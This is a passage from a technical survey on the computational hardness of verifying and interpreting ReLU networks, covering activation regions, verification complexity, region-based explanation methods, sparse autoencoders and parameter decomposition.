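The argument does not show which descriptions lack short proofs, and this can depend on the proof system. For example, the claim that 11 pigeons fit into 10 holes with no two sharing a hole can be written as a formula with 561 clauses and 110 variables, one for each pairing of a pigeon with a hole. The corresponding network has 1,001 units in its first hidden layer and one in its second, and its output is always 0. Anyone who knows what the variables stand for can see why, since there are more pigeons than holes. But Armin Haken proved in 1985 that the shortest proofs of this fact in resolution, the system on which most SAT-solving programs rely, grow exponentially with the number of holes. Cook had already found short proofs in a richer system in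 1976. Understanding a network can therefore make a proof much shorter, although it cannot do so in every case if NP and coNP differ.

The problem is still hard when small errors are allowed. According to *Geometric Path Enumeration for Equivalence Verification of Neural Networks* (2021), it is also coNP-complete to decide whether the outputs of two ReLU networks always differ by less than a given amount.

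Restricting the networks can make these questions easier to answer. The efficient equivalence test by Gegenfurtner and colleagues, described in the third section, requires a first hidden layer no wider than the input and excludes exceptional weight settings. It does not cover the SAT networks, whose first hidden layer has more than four times as many units as there are inputs. Gegenfurtner and colleagues note that dropping either restriction makes the problem coNP-hard.

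### Verification

Verification is the problem of proving that every input in a given set leads to an output in a permitted set, where linear inequalities define both sets. In 2017, Guy Katz and colleagues published a proof that finding a violation is NP-complete for ReLU networks, but their argument that the problem belongs to NP had a gap. The obvious certificate is an input that violates the requirement, but writing it down might take a great many digits. Sälzer and Lange (2021), in *Reachability Is NP-Complete Even for the Simplest Neural Networks*, instead use an activation pattern as the certificate. Solving a linear program then shows whether the pattern's region contains a violation. *Revisiting Differential Verification* (2024) uses the same repair for checking that two networks nearly agree.

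The nonlinear units make verification hard. If every unit passes on its preactivation unchanged, the problem reduces to a linear program, as *Verification of Neural Networks (Lecture Notes)* (2026) explains. But one layer of ReLU units is enough to make verification coNP-hard, even if the network has a single output. Froese, Grillo and Skutella (2024) prove this in *Complexity of Injectivity and Verification of ReLU Neural Networks* for any full-dimensional set of inputs.

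With one hidden layer, then, it is easy to tell whether the output is always 0 but hard to tell whether it is ever positive. An algorithm can look for bends one hyperplane at a time, but the largest output depends on which units are active together, and there can be exponentially many combinations. *Parameterized Hardness of Zonotope Containment and Neural Network Verification* (Froese, Grillo and colleagues, 2025) shows that even approximating the largest output within any constant factor is NP-hard. It also shows that it is NP-hard to compute how fast the output can change as the input changes, which is a common measure of robustness.

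### Questions about the reasons for a decision

A user may also want to know which features of an input led to a decision. In 2020, Pablo Barceló, Mikaël Monet, Jorge Pérez and Bernardo Subercaseaux studied such questions for classifiers whose features are all 0 or 1. In 2024, Shahaf Bassan, Guy Amir and Guy Katz added questions about all inputs at once. The first three rows of the table come from the 2020 study and the last from the 2024 study.

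| Question | Linear classifier | Decision tree | ReLU network |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| How few features must change to reverse this decision? | Efficient | Efficient | NP-complete |
| How few features settle this decision, whatever the others are? | Efficient | NP-complete | Σ₂ᵖ-complete |
| If some features are fixed, how many inputs does the classifier accept? | #P-complete | Efficient | #P-complete |
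| How few features settle the decision for every input? | coNP-complete | Efficient | coNP-complete |

The class Σ₂ᵖ contains NP and is probably larger. For a ReLU network, even checking whether a proposed set of features is enough to determine the network's decision is coNP-complete, so finding the smallest such set is likely to be harder.

A linear classifier adds up the weights of the features that are present and compares the sum with a threshold. To find the fewest features that settle a decision, one can rank the features by how much they support it and add them in order, strongest first, until the rest can no longer reverse it. Counting the inputs that the classifier accepts has no such shortcut, because it requires knowing how many combinations of weights reach the threshold. With a decision tree, one can count the accepted inputs at each leaf and add the counts.

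The last row is hard for linear classifiers for a similar reason. Suppose all the weights are whole numbers and the classifier accepts an input if the weights of the features present add up to at least 1,000. A feature with a weight of 1 can change the result only if some of the other weights add up to exactly 999. Deciding whether they can is the subset-sum problem, which is NP-complete.

Every question is at least as hard to answer for ReLU networks as for linear classifiers and trees, but each of those models also has some hard questions. A model that people usually call interpretable may therefore still make a particular question hard to answer. The entries for trees measure difficulty relative to the tree's size, so even an efficient algorithm is of little use if a network's tree has billions of leaves.

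In 2025, Federico Adolfi, Martina Vilas and Todd Wareham studied circuits, which are parts of a network that can produce some behaviour on their own. They found that many versions of the search for a smallest circuit are intractable and several kinds of approximation are no easier, but some less demanding searches are efficient.

### Networks with few inputs

In the proofs so far, the number of inputs can grow. If the number of inputs d and the number of hidden layers L are both fixed, an algorithm by Froese and colleagues lists all the regions in polynomial time. It works layer by layer, like Preto and Finger's in the previous section, but it lists only the combinations that a layer's hyperplanes can produce instead of trying both cases for every unit. For layers of n units, the running time is n^(Ld) times a polynomial in the length of the network's description. Solving one linear program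 per region then answers a verification question.

This running time is polynomial only in a formal sense if Ld, the number of hidden layers times the number of inputs, is large. With two hidden layers and 10 inputs, doubling the width could multiply the time by 2²⁰, or about a million. Froese and colleagues show that, if the Exponential Time Hypothesis holds, the exponent in any algorithm's worst-case running time must grow in proportion to the number of inputs when the depth is fixed, and in proportion to the depth when the number of inputs is fixed.

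The proof for a fixed depth starts from the problem of deciding whether a graph whose points have k colours contains k points, one of each colour, that are all joined to each other. Froese and colleagues translate the graph into a network with one hidden layer and only k inputs. If such a group exists, the network's maximum is k + k(k − 1)/2, the total number of points and lines in the group. Otherwise, the maximum is lower by at least 1. Under the hypothesis, solving the graph problem takes time with an exponent proportional to k, so finding the maximum does too.

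Verification is NP-hard even for networks with a single input, if the depth can grow. A deep network can extract many yes-or-no choices from one number. In the sawtooth network from the second section, for example, whether the value at each layer is above or below ½ determines which of the 2^L pieces contains the input.

### What current programs can handle

These results all concern the worst case. The networks in the proofs were built by hand from formulas and graphs, and no theorem shows whether training tends to produce equally hard networks or avoid them. Having few regions does not guarantee that a network is easy to analyse, because the zero function in the SAT construction has only one region and is still hard to recognise.

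The usual way to list the regions of a trained network starts from the region containing any one input. For each unit, a linear program determines whether the unit's inequality forms a side of the region or follows from the other inequalities. If it forms a side, switching the unit's digit in the activation pattern gives the neighbouring region across that side, and the search continues from there. Gaines and Bi (2026) prove in *Characterizing the Discrete Geometry of ReLU Networks* that, for almost all weights, the regions of a network with d inputs have at most 2d sides on average, however wide or deep the network is. With eight inputs, a region therefore needs at most 16 inequalities on average, even if the network has hundreds of units.

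Yarbrough, Wayment and colleagues (2026), in *Hyperlyve*, speed up the search by running it in parallel. Once the program finds a region made by one layer, it can search for the smaller regions inside it independently of the rest of the input space. The table shows some of their results on a 64-core processor. Each count covers only a bounded set of inputs.

| Network | Inputs | Hidden layers | Regions | Seconds |
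| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| TaxiNet (steering an aircraft on the ground) | 2 | 7, with 1,064 units in all | 280,217 | 77.6 |
| ACAS Xu (avoiding collisions between aircraft) | 5 | 6 of 50 units | 39,835 | 8.0 |
| LunarLander (landing a simulated spacecraft) | 8 | 2 of 64 units | 734 | 4.6 |
| Rejoin (flying in formation) | 8 | 2 of 256 units | 6,370,164 | 940.2 |

Two other programs that produce the same kind of list did not finish on TaxiNet or Rejoin within an hour. The region counts are far below the worst-case value of n^(Ld), which for ACAS Xu is 50³⁰, or about 10⁵¹.

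Gaines and Bi listed regions over the whole input space. Their largest complete lists averaged about 5 million regions, for networks with five inputs and four layers of 16 units. For a network that predicts Californian house prices, with eight inputs and 128 hidden units, they stopped the search after 8 million regions. The LunarLander network has the same number of inputs and units but only 734 regions in its domain, so a network's size is a poor guide to the length of its list, which also depends on the set of inputs and the training.

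None of these lists covers an entire image classifier, from pixels to output. For MNIST, Gaines and Bi analysed only the last three layers, which have eight units each, and treated five values computed by earlier layers as the input.

Yarbrough and colleagues use their lists to prove that control systems are stable. One step is to check that a network's output is zero at one point and positive everywhere else in a given domain. They prove that this check is coNP-complete if only the weights are available. The check is easy if the corners of all the regions are also available, because an affine function on a bounded region is smallest at one of the corners. However, finding the corners can take exponential time.

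Programs that verify one property at a time can handle much larger networks because they don't need to list all the regions. *The 6th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2025)* (Kaulen, Ladner and colleagues, 2025) reports on an annual contest between such programs. The winner, α,β-CROWN, computes linear upper and lower bounds on the output that hold for all the inputs in question. If the bounds are too loose to show whether the property holds, it splits the problem, for example into one case where a certain unit is on and another where it is off, and computes new bounds for each. In the worst case the number of splits is exponential.

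The 25 sets of test problems included one based on VGG-16, an image classifier whose standard version has about 138 million parameters. A typical question in the contest is whether a classifier's decision stays the same for all images within a small distance of a given one. Many units do not switch within that distance, so few regions matter. A positive answer does not cover images further away. A program that runs out of time on a question scores no points for it.

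The contest's rules reflect the difference between NP and coNP. When two programs disagreed about whether a property held, the organisers accepted a claim of violation only if the program supplied an input that violated the property, which they could check by running the network. They required no comparable evidence for a claim that the property held.

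## Explaining one input by its own region

Most of the hard problems in the previous section involve many inputs at once. A user who wants to know how a network arrived at its output for a single input can ask for just the affine function on that input's region and the inequalities that define the region. A computer can calculate both quickly from the weights, and anyone can check them by repeating the calculation.

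### OpenBox

Chu, Hu and colleagues (2018), in *Exact and Consistent Interpretation for Piecewise Linear Neural Networks*, call their version of this method OpenBox. It explains classifiers that end with softmax. Softmax preserves the order of the scores, so within one region the network acts as a linear classifier. OpenBox collects these classifiers from the training data:

1. Run a training input through the network and record its activation pattern.
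2. If the pattern is new, multiply out the weights to get the affine function and the inequalities, and store them.
3. Remove the inequalities that follow from the others.
4. Repeat for the next training input.

If a later input has a pattern not in the collection, OpenBox calculates the missing entry from the weights. The coefficients show how much each feature counts for or against a class, and the inequalities show why the input belongs to its region.

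Chu and colleagues trained one network to tell ankle boots from bags and another to tell coats from pullovers, using images from Fashion-MNIST. Each network had 784 inputs and 10 hidden units and was trained on 8,000 images. These images fell into 78 regions in the first network and 23 in the second.

Experiments compared OpenBox with LIME, a popular method that makes random changes to an input, records the network's outputs and fits a simple linear model to them. LIME was too slow to process all the images within 24 hours, so the experiments used 600 test images for each task. The test of exactness compared the probabilities calculated from each explanation with the network's own. OpenBox matched the network on every image, as it had to, because its formula is the network's own calculation multiplied out. LIME was less exact, especially on coats and pullovers, and some of its "probabilities"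 lay outside the range from 0 to 1.

Consistency was measured by the cosine similarity between each image's coefficients and those of its nearest neighbour, which is 1 if one list is a positive multiple of the other and 0 if they are perpendicular. OpenBox scored 1 on about half of the images, because these shared a region with their nearest neighbour. The other half had a different formula from their nearest neighbour, even with only 10 hidden units. LIME scored lower than OpenBox throughout.

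In a third test, Chu and colleagues set the pixels with the largest coefficients to zero and measured how much the network's prediction changed. Removing the pixels chosen by OpenBox changed the prediction more than removing those chosen by LIME. They ran this test on networks trained to have nonnegative and mostly zero weights. In these networks, one region contained 7,988 of the 8,000 boots and bags, and another contained 7,874 of the 8,000 coats and pullovers. One formula therefore covered nearly all the images in each set, which made the task much easier for a method that explains one region at a time.

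The constraint on the weights also made the coefficients more readable. Drawn as an image, the coefficients of the ordinary coat-and-pullover network look cluttered, while those of the constrained network highlight the collar, chest and shoulders. Test accuracy was 86.8 per cent without the constraint and 86.7 per cent with it. But the constrained network is a different network, so its coefficients don't explain the ordinary one.

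### Re3

*Mechanistic Interpretability of ReLU Neural Networks Through Piecewise-Affine Mapping* (Barua, Ahmed and Begum, 2026) presents a similar method called Re3. It calculates the affine function for one input, multiplies each coefficient by the value of its feature, and converts the results into contributions to the predicted probability. Re3 needs only the region of that input. OpenBox calculates only the regions that contain data, although Barua and colleagues say it has to list every region.

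Tests of Re3 used MNIST, Fashion-MNIST and five other data sets, ranging from 150 iris flowers to 253,680 responses to a health survey. For those five, the networks had 8, 12 or 28 hidden units in one, two or three layers. In one test, which repeated the explanations with 50 random seeds, Re3 ranked the features identically every time. For Spambase, a collection of emails with 57 features, the rankings from different LIME runs had an average correlation of only 0.09. SHAP, which divides the output among the features using a rule from game theory, reached 0.51. Any method without random sampling would get a perfect score on this test. It shows that Re3 is reproducible, but not that its explanation of one email also applies to a similar email.

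Barua and colleagues also examined which units produce the output. Many units were inactive for a given input, and a few of the active ones dominated. In the iris network with eight hidden units, all eight could be active, but usually only one or two dominated. In the network with two hidden layers, the output for one flower depended mainly on three first-layer units that fed a single second-layer unit. Barua and colleagues see such patterns as a guide to simplifying networks. However, a unit that contributes little to one output may still be needed. An inactive unit adds nothing to the affine function, but its inequality may bound the region, and it may have a large effect when active.

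### The length of one explanation

For a network with d inputs, k outputs and N hidden units, the affine function consists of k(d + 1) numbers: d coefficients and a constant for each output. There are up to N inequalities of d + 1 numbers each, so the full explanation takes up to

(k + N)(d + 1)

numbers. For the network with 784 inputs, 32 hidden units and 10 outputs from the third section, this is 42 × 785 = 32,970. The entire network has only 25,450 parameters, so an explanation of one input can be longer than the exact description of all 4.3 billion regions.

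The difference grows with depth. A network with three hidden layers of 32 units has 27,562 parameters, but describing one region takes up to 83,210 numbers. A unit in the second or third layer has only 32 incoming weights, while its inequality has a coefficient for each of the 784 pixels. To see only why the network scored 4 higher than 9, a user can subtract one output's formula from the other, which leaves 785 numbers plus the inequalities.

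Removing redundant inequalities can shorten the explanation. *Empirical Studies on the Properties of Linear Regions in Deep Neural Networks* (Zhang and Wu, 2020) describes the usual test. For an inequality g(x) ≥ 0, a linear program finds the smallest value of g among the points that satisfy all the other inequalities. If this value is at least 0, the inequality is redundant. For example, the six-unit network in the first section has a region defined by x > 0 and y > x, along with other inequalities such as y > 0. When x ≥ 0 and y ≥ x, the smallest possible value of y is 0, so y > 0 is redundant. The inequality x > 0 has to stay because x could be any negative number without it.

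The computer must test the inequalities one at a time and delete each redundant one before testing the next. Otherwise, if two units had the same boundary, each unit's inequality would make the other's redundant and the computer would delete both. Zhang and Wu note that the test requires a great deal of computation when there are thousands of inequalities.

In a plane, about four inequalities per region remain on average, however many units there are. *Deep ReLU Networks Have Surprisingly Simple Polytopes* (2023) gives a short argument for this. If we cut a quadrilateral repeatedly, each cut through a region adds one region. The cut becomes a side of both pieces and splits at most two existing sides, so the total number of sides rises by at most four.

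Gaines and Bi proved a general bound of at most 2d sides per region on average, but it is less helpful for images. With 784 pixels it allows 1,568 inequalities, so it doesn't guarantee a shorter description for a network with fewer hidden units than that. In the 32-unit network, no inequality is redundant if the weight vectors are linearly independent, because every region then has a neighbour across each of the 32 hyperplanes. The bound is also an average over all regions, most of which may contain no real data. In the constrained networks that Chu and colleagues examined, the region with the most images could be described with only two inequalities for boots and bags and four for coats and pullovers.

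### How many inputs share a region

If many inputs share a region, a user can study one long explanation and apply it to all of them. The results of Barua and colleagues show how this depends on the data and the network.

| Data set | Samples | Features | Test samples in the largest region, 8 hidden units | Test samples in the largest region, 28 hidden units |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Iris flowers | 150 | 4 | 47% | 27% |
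| Wheat seeds | 210 | 7 | 19% | 17% |
| Phone movements | 31,991 | 6 | 13% | 4% |
| Health survey | 253,680 | 16 | 67% | 5% |
| Spambase emails | 4,601 | 57 | 11% | 4% |

With 28 hidden units, the health survey's training data occupied 1,456 regions, an average of about 139 people per region. The roughly 3,680 training emails occupied 1,981 regions, an average of fewer than two emails per region. The test emails occupied 507 regions, and 235 of these contained no training email. Explanations made only for the training emails' regions would therefore not cover nearly half of the regions that the test emails occupied.

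Images rarely share a region. He, Lei and colleagues (2021), in *Neural networks behave as hash encoders*, measure sharing with a redundancy ratio. If n inputs occupy m regions, the ratio is (n − m)/n, which is 0 when every input has its own region. The ratio was almost zero for several standard image classifiers trained on MNIST or on CIFAR-10, a collection of small colour photographs. Sattelberg, Cavalieri and colleagues (2023), in *Locally linear attributes of ReLU neural networks*, report that less than 1 per cent of MNIST training images share a region, even in simple networks.

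Very narrow networks are an exception. In networks with one hidden layer, He and colleagues found that the ratio on MNIST was near 1 at the smallest widths and fell to almost 0 as the layer became wider. Wide enough networks had a ratio near 0 even before training, so separate regions for separate images are not evidence that a network has memorised them.

Barua and colleagues reduced the number of occupied regions by first passing the images through convolutional layers. MNIST images occupied between 9,921 and 9,996 regions without these layers, nearly one per image, and between 3,227 and 6,623 with them. But the explanations then referred to 128 features from the convolutional layers, and a user would still need an explanation of what those features meant.

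He and colleagues also found that random inputs shared regions much more often than MNIST images did, with a redundancy ratio above 0.8. They suggest that training makes regions smaller near real data. The comparison is weak evidence for this because they drew the random points from a ball of radius 1. In 784 dimensions, two such points are usually about 1.4 apart, compared with about 10 for two MNIST images. Points so close together would share regions more often even if all the regions were the same size.

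### How far one formula applies

The distance from an input x to the nearest boundary is easy to calculate. If gᵢ(x) is the formula for unit i's preactivation within the region, the distance to that unit's boundary is |gᵢ(x)| divided by the length of gᵢ's coefficient vector. The smallest of these distances is the radius within which the explanation is exact. This calculation doesn't require removing redundant inequalities first.

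Barua and colleagues measured boundary distances for the iris networks after scaling each feature to a standard deviation of 1. With one hidden layer, 73 per cent of the test flowers were within 0.5 of a boundary, so changing one feature by half a standard deviation, or several by less, could mean the formula no longer applies.

They report that this share rose to 93 per cent with three hidden layers. Their measure divides a unit's preactivation by the length of its incoming weight vector, which gives a distance between outputs of the previous layer. In deeper networks, this is not the distance in the input space. At the input (1, 3) in the six-unit example, the measure is 1.15 for the first unit of the second layer, although that unit's boundary, y = x, is 1.41 away.

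Zhu, Lin and Tang (2020), in *Bounding The Number of Linear Regions in Local Area for Neural Networks*, found that the average distance to the nearest boundary first increased and then decreased during training. The trend was clearer around training and test data than around random points.

Suppose one unit switches on when the input crosses a region boundary. Let g be the unit's preactivation, and let u list how much each network output changes when the unit's activity increases by one. The new region's formula is the old one plus g(x)u. Since g is zero at the boundary, the old formula still approximates the output well just beyond it. But the coefficients, which explain the output, change abruptly by u times the coefficients of g.

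In the six-unit example, the output is −x above the line y = x and −y below it. The inputs (1, 1.01) and (1, 0.99) fall on opposite sides of this line and give almost equal outputs, −1 and −0.99. But the first formula uses only x and the second only y, so the cosine similarity of their coefficients is 0. A user who asked which feature was responsible for the output would get different answers for two nearly identical inputs.

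### Are neighbouring formulas similar?

Such large changes might be rare in trained networks. If most units have little effect when they switch, an explanation could remain nearly correct across many regions. Hanin and Rolnick prove that, for almost all weights, two activation regions have different affine functions if each pattern has at least one active unit in every layer, but these functions can still be similar.

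There is some evidence that nearby regions have similar affine functions. *Optimization with Region-Reduced ReLU Neural Networks* (2026) describes a 2022 analysis that found this for many regions in trained networks. A study by He and colleagues found that images of the same class tend to have similar activation patterns. They classified MNIST images by comparing only the images' patterns, with 98.6 to 99.5 per cent accuracy across five standard architectures. When two patterns are similar, the regions' formulas share many terms, although a single differing unit can change the coefficients a great deal.

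Sattelberg and colleagues replaced the formulas of individual MNIST images with averages of similar formulas. With ten averages per digit, accuracy fell from 99.1 to 96.6 per cent for an Inception network and from 98.9 to 81.7 per cent for a ResNet. They grouped the formulas by their coefficients rather than by how close the images were, so even the Inception result doesn't show that neighbouring images have similar explanations.

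*Complexity of Linear Regions in Deep Networks* shows that the number of regions along a line grows with the number of units in random networks. A path between two images may therefore cross many boundaries, and small changes to the formula at each one can add up.

For a particular input, a user can calculate the formulas at a few hundred nearby points and compare them. If they differ widely, the original explanation is fragile. Even if they are similar, an unsampled region nearby may have a very different formula. Ruling this out requires searching all the regions in the neighbourhood, and their number can again be exponential.

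## Approximate descriptions that group or replace regions

A user who accepts some error can have a shorter description. One approach treats many similar regions as one. Another replaces all or part of the network with something simpler that behaves almost the same. In both cases, the user needs to know how large the error can be.

### The polytope lens

Black and colleagues, who call regions polytopes, proposed a "polytope lens" that uses groups of neighbouring regions as the basic unit for explaining a network. They proposed it because individual units often have no single meaning. For example, one unit in InceptionV1 responds to both dog noses and metal poles. Many researchers therefore look for meaningful directions, which are weighted combinations of units, but a direction's effect can depend on how far an activation vector extends along it. When Black and colleagues scaled up one layer's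 activations for a picture of a cougar, the network classified it as a cheetah. In a purely linear network, scaling would not change the predicted class.

Regions offer an explanation, because a longer vector may lie in a different region with a different affine function. Black and colleagues expected neighbouring regions to have similar functions and therefore similar meanings. They made three predictions:

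1. A direction with several meanings passes through several groups of regions, each with one meaning.
2. Boundaries are denser between inputs of different classes than between inputs of the same class.
3. A direction loses its usual meaning where it crosses a dense band of boundaries.

They tested these on InceptionV1 and GPT-2 small. GPT-2 uses GELU, which is not piecewise linear, so recording which preactivations are positive gives a pattern for each input, but the model is not exactly linear across the inputs that share a pattern.

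To test the first prediction, Black and colleagues clustered activation vectors and looked at the inputs in each cluster. Most clusters had one recognisable theme, such as a kind of animal, strings of DNA letters or an emotional state. Clustering only the patterns of zeros and ones also worked. One cluster in an early layer of GPT-2 small grouped "http" with "https", and one in a later layer grouped different terms for the patients in medical trials. Black and colleagues count this as support for the prediction. However, they also extracted 64 directions from one layer of GPT-2 small, and these mostly had single meanings too. The clusters show that small groups of regions tend to have one meaning, but not that an ambiguous direction breaks up into such groups.

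The second test measured a density, the number of units that differed between two images' patterns divided by the distance between their activation vectors. In the trained InceptionV1, this density was lower for two images of the same class than for two of different classes. The difference was small but statistically clear, and it grew towards the output. An untrained network did not have a lower density within classes.

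The third prediction was only partly right. As Black and colleagues shrank an activation vector towards zero, it crossed a dense shell of boundaries about halfway. As they lengthened it, it crossed fewer and fewer boundaries, but the predicted class still changed often. Boundaries may therefore mark how far a vector can shrink before its direction changes meaning, but not how far it can grow.

Black and colleagues were unsure whether these gains were worth the extra difficulty of reasoning about regions. Clusters also don't break an input down into separate features. If images vary in 20 independent yes-or-no features, 20 directions can describe them, but describing them using clusters with one meaning each takes 2²⁰ clusters, or more than a million.

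Another objection is that interpretable directions are enough. In a transformer, layer normalisation rescales each activation vector to a roughly fixed length before a layer processes it. Rescaling doesn't change what a direction means, but it may move the vector into another region, and the scaling factor depends on everything else the vector represents. Training should therefore favour meaningful directions over meaningful regions. On this view, a nonlinear layer turns one set of meaningful directions into another, and the task is to explain how.

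Black and colleagues had already conceded that regions would add little if networks represent things mainly as directions. In reply to the objection, they agreed that normalisation could make networks do this, but pointed out that directions and regions can both be meaningful. For example, if every boundary passes through the origin, lengthening a vector never moves it out of its region. They also argued that the layers are still nonlinear, so a full explanation must account for that nonlinearity somewhere.

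### Merging regions into regimes

To get a usable model out of grouped regions, Cheng, Na and Li (2026), in *REALM*, merge them into a small number of regimes and fit a linear model to each. They do this in four steps:

1. Train a student network with one wide hidden layer to imitate the original network, which has more layers.
2. Record the student's activation pattern for every training input and cluster the patterns into K regimes. Each regime is then a union of the student's activation regions.
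3. Fit a linear model in each regime, with a penalty that pushes unneeded coefficients towards zero. The prediction is a weighted average of these models, but one of them usually has nearly all the weight.
4. Fit a separate linear classifier, the explanatory gate, that predicts an input's regime from its features.

The linear models show how each feature affects a prediction, and the gate shows why an input belongs to its regime. A feature's effect can change sign between regimes. In the model of Californian house prices, the coefficient for house age is 0.74 in one regime and −0.33 in another.

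Cheng and colleagues tested the method on three tabular and three image datasets. For the tabular data, the original networks had hidden layers of 256 and 64 units, and the student networks had 256 units.

| Data set | Regimes | Measure | One linear model | REALM | Original network |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Bicycle rentals per hour | 50 | Error (lower is better) | 203.5 | 142.3 | 89.5 |
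| Californian house prices | 150 | Error (lower is better) | 0.830 | 0.608 | 0.515 |
| Forest cover type | 30 | Ranking score (1 is perfect) | 0.937 | 0.963 | 0.995 |

REALM's error falls between that of a single linear model and that of the network on all three datasets. It is 59 per cent higher than the network's for bicycle rentals and 18 per cent higher for house prices. The student networks were almost as accurate as the original networks, so nearly all of the added error comes from merging regions and fitting linear models to them. Cheng and colleagues report that REALM with 10 regimes nearly matched the original network on MNIST.

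Adding regimes does not always improve accuracy. For bicycle rentals, the error was lowest with 10 regimes, at 134.7, and rose with more. For house prices and forest cover, accuracy kept improving up to 200 regimes. But with 150 regimes, the gate for house prices often failed to identify the right regime, scoring 0.74 on a scale where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect, while the gates for the other two tables scored at least 0.98.

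The number of regimes is also a poor measure of description length. The 50 linear models for bicycle rentals contain 1,000 numbers and the gate another 1,000, compared with about 21,600 weights and biases in the original network. For MNIST, though, each linear model takes 2,304 features from a convolutional layer and scores 10 digits, so ten models contain 230,500 numbers. The original network has only about 18,000, assuming its pooling layers halve the image as usual. The penalty removed very little, since the model for the largest regime kept about 2,290 of the 2,304 features.

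Using the gate instead of the student's activation patterns to choose the regime means the student's hidden layer can be discarded. This worsened results by at most 1.6 per cent on any data set. If each input then uses only the model for its most likely regime, each regime is a polyhedron with one linear model, so verification is as easy as with a list of regions. The verification result applies to REALM, not to the original network. Cheng and colleagues measured accuracy against the correct answers in the data, but that accuracy is not a measure of how often REALM and the original network agree.

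### Sparse features

Grouping fails when an input has many independent features, because every combination needs its own group. A sparse autoencoder instead describes each input by a short list of features. It is a small network trained to reproduce an activation vector x from a larger model, using far more units than x has coordinates. Like the one-hidden-layer network in the third section, it outputs a constant plus one affine term for each active unit, so it has its own activation regions and is affine on each. Unlike that network, it is trained to keep only a few units active at once, so a short list of active units identifies each region.

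An autoencoder applied to GPT-2 small might have 16,384 features, of which 32 are active for each input. There are about 2³³⁰ ways to choose 32 features, so naming the active ones takes about 330 bits, compared with 16,384 at one bit per feature. With eight bits for the strength of each active feature, the full description of one vector takes about 586 bits. The vector has 768 coordinates and takes 6,144 bits at the same precision.

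The description of each input is short, but a reader also needs the dictionary of features, so the full description is long. The autoencoder has about 25.2 million parameters, while the feed-forward layer of GPT-2 small that produces such a vector has only 4.7 million.

In 2024, Kola Ayonrinde, Michael Pearce and Lee Sharkey proposed judging autoencoders by description length, the number of bits needed to communicate the activations to a given accuracy. Counting only active features rewards very large dictionaries. In the extreme case, each training input has its own feature and activates only that one, which amounts to memorising the data. On MNIST, description length favoured features that represent substantial line segments over both whole memorised digits and tiny fragments. Ayonrinde, Pearce and Sharkey also require that a reader be able to understand each feature separately and then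 add up the effects, which a low bit count does not guarantee.

An autoencoder describes what a layer's activations contain, but not how the layer computed them. Transcoders, which Jacob Dunefsky, Philippe Chlenski and Neel Nanda applied to language models in 2024, also use few active features, but they predict a feed-forward layer's output from its input. They can replace a layer that uses GELU or SiLU with a piecewise-linear one, so the region view applies to the replacement, though not to the original.

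The replacements are far from exact. When Leo Gao and colleagues at OpenAI passed GPT-4's activations through an autoencoder with 16 million features, the model performed like one trained with about a tenth of the computing power. In 2025, Emmanuel Ameisen, Jack Lindsey and colleagues at Anthropic replaced all the feed-forward layers of an 18-layer language model with transcoders. The resulting model chose the same next word or word fragment as the original about half the time. They could recover the exact output for a single prompt by holding attention fixed and adding back the remaining errors, but those corrections were specific to that prompt.

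The features are also not unique. Gonçalo Paulo and Nora Belrose trained autoencoders with 131,000 features on the same layer of Llama 3 8B, changing only the random seed, and found that only 30 per cent of the features matched. Different dictionaries can therefore give similarly short descriptions of the same activations. Researchers at Google DeepMind reported in 2025 that autoencoder features were less useful for detecting harmful requests than simple linear classifiers trained directly on the activations, so a short description can still perform badly on the query a user cares about.

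### Splitting up the weights

Parameter decomposition describes a network's weights instead of its activations. In 2025, Dan Braun, Lucius Bushnaq and colleagues introduced a method that writes all of a network's parameters as a sum of components. The method trains the components to add up to the original parameters, with only a few needed for any one input and each one simple in the sense that its matrices have low rank.

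For a given input, one can remove the unneeded components and run the rest of the network. The remaining network is still a ReLU network with its own regions, so it is more complex than an affine function. But a component may play the same role for many inputs in different regions.

Writing a full-rank matrix exactly as a sum of rank-one components does not shorten its description. A matrix with 768 rows and 3,072 columns has about 2.36 million entries. Each rank-one component is the product of a column and a row, which takes 3,840 numbers. A full-rank matrix of this size needs at least 768 components, or about 2.95 million numbers. As with sparse features, any saving would come from a reader needing only part of the description for a given input.

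Braun, Bushnaq and colleagues tested their method on toy networks and recovered the mechanisms they believed the networks contained. One of these networks appeared to compute 100 simple functions with 50 ReLU units. Later in 2025, a group including Jai Bhagat and Stefan Heimersheim found that this network's good performance depended on noise in the training labels, which casts doubt on whether it computes more functions than it has units. This weakens the test, because researchers can confirm that the method recovered the right mechanism only if they already know what it is.

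Bushnaq, Braun and Sharkey described the first method as impractical because of how much computation it needs and how sensitive it is to its settings. Their replacement, stochastic parameter decomposition, splits each weight matrix into rank-one pieces and learns to predict how important each piece is for a given input. During training, it randomly weakens the pieces it predicts are unimportant and checks that the output barely changes. It worked on somewhat larger networks than the first method did and identified the known mechanisms in toy networks more accurately. The random checks are evidence that the pieces predicted to be unimportant don't matter, but they don't prove it for every input.

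### A ReLU layer that approximates an integral

*Modular addition without black-boxes* (Yip, Agrawal and colleagues, 2024) gives a short description of the ReLU layer in one small network. The description covers every input and has a proven limit on part of its error. The network is a one-layer transformer trained to add two whole numbers from 0 to 58 and give the remainder after division by 59. For example, 50 and 20 sum to 70, so the answer is 11. There are 59² = 3,481 possible inputs. The transformer's attention is held constant, so it has no softmax to compute and is a ReLU network with one hidden layer of 512 units.

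Earlier researchers had found that the network represents numbers as angles on a circle and that the layer doubles these angles. But they had confirmed the doubling only by running the layer on every input. Yip and colleagues set out to explain how the units double the angles.

Nearly every unit responds mainly to one frequency. Write k for 2π/59 times a whole number, which in the main network is 12, 18, 21 or 22. For inputs a and b, unit i in the group for k has a preactivation roughly proportional to

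cos(k(a − b)/2) × cos(k(a + b)/2 + φᵢ)

where φᵢ is an angle specific to the unit, called its phase. The unit's weight for each possible answer c is roughly proportional to cos(kc + 2φᵢ). The phase in the second formula is almost exactly double the phase in the first, and the phases within a group are spread roughly evenly around the circle.

The first cosine in the preactivation is the same for all the units in a group, so it only scales their total and sets its sign. When it is positive, the group's score for the answer c is proportional to the sum of

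wᵢ × max(0, cos(k(a + b)/2 + φᵢ)) × cos(kc + 2φᵢ)

over its units, where wᵢ is a positive weight. Such a sum is how one estimates the area under a curve with rectangles. Each unit supplies one rectangle of width wᵢ, and the rest of the expression is its height, which may be negative. The sum therefore approximates the integral of max(0, cos(k(a + b)/2 + φ)) × cos(kc + 2φ) as φ goes once around the circle, and this equals

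⅔ cos(k(a + b − c))

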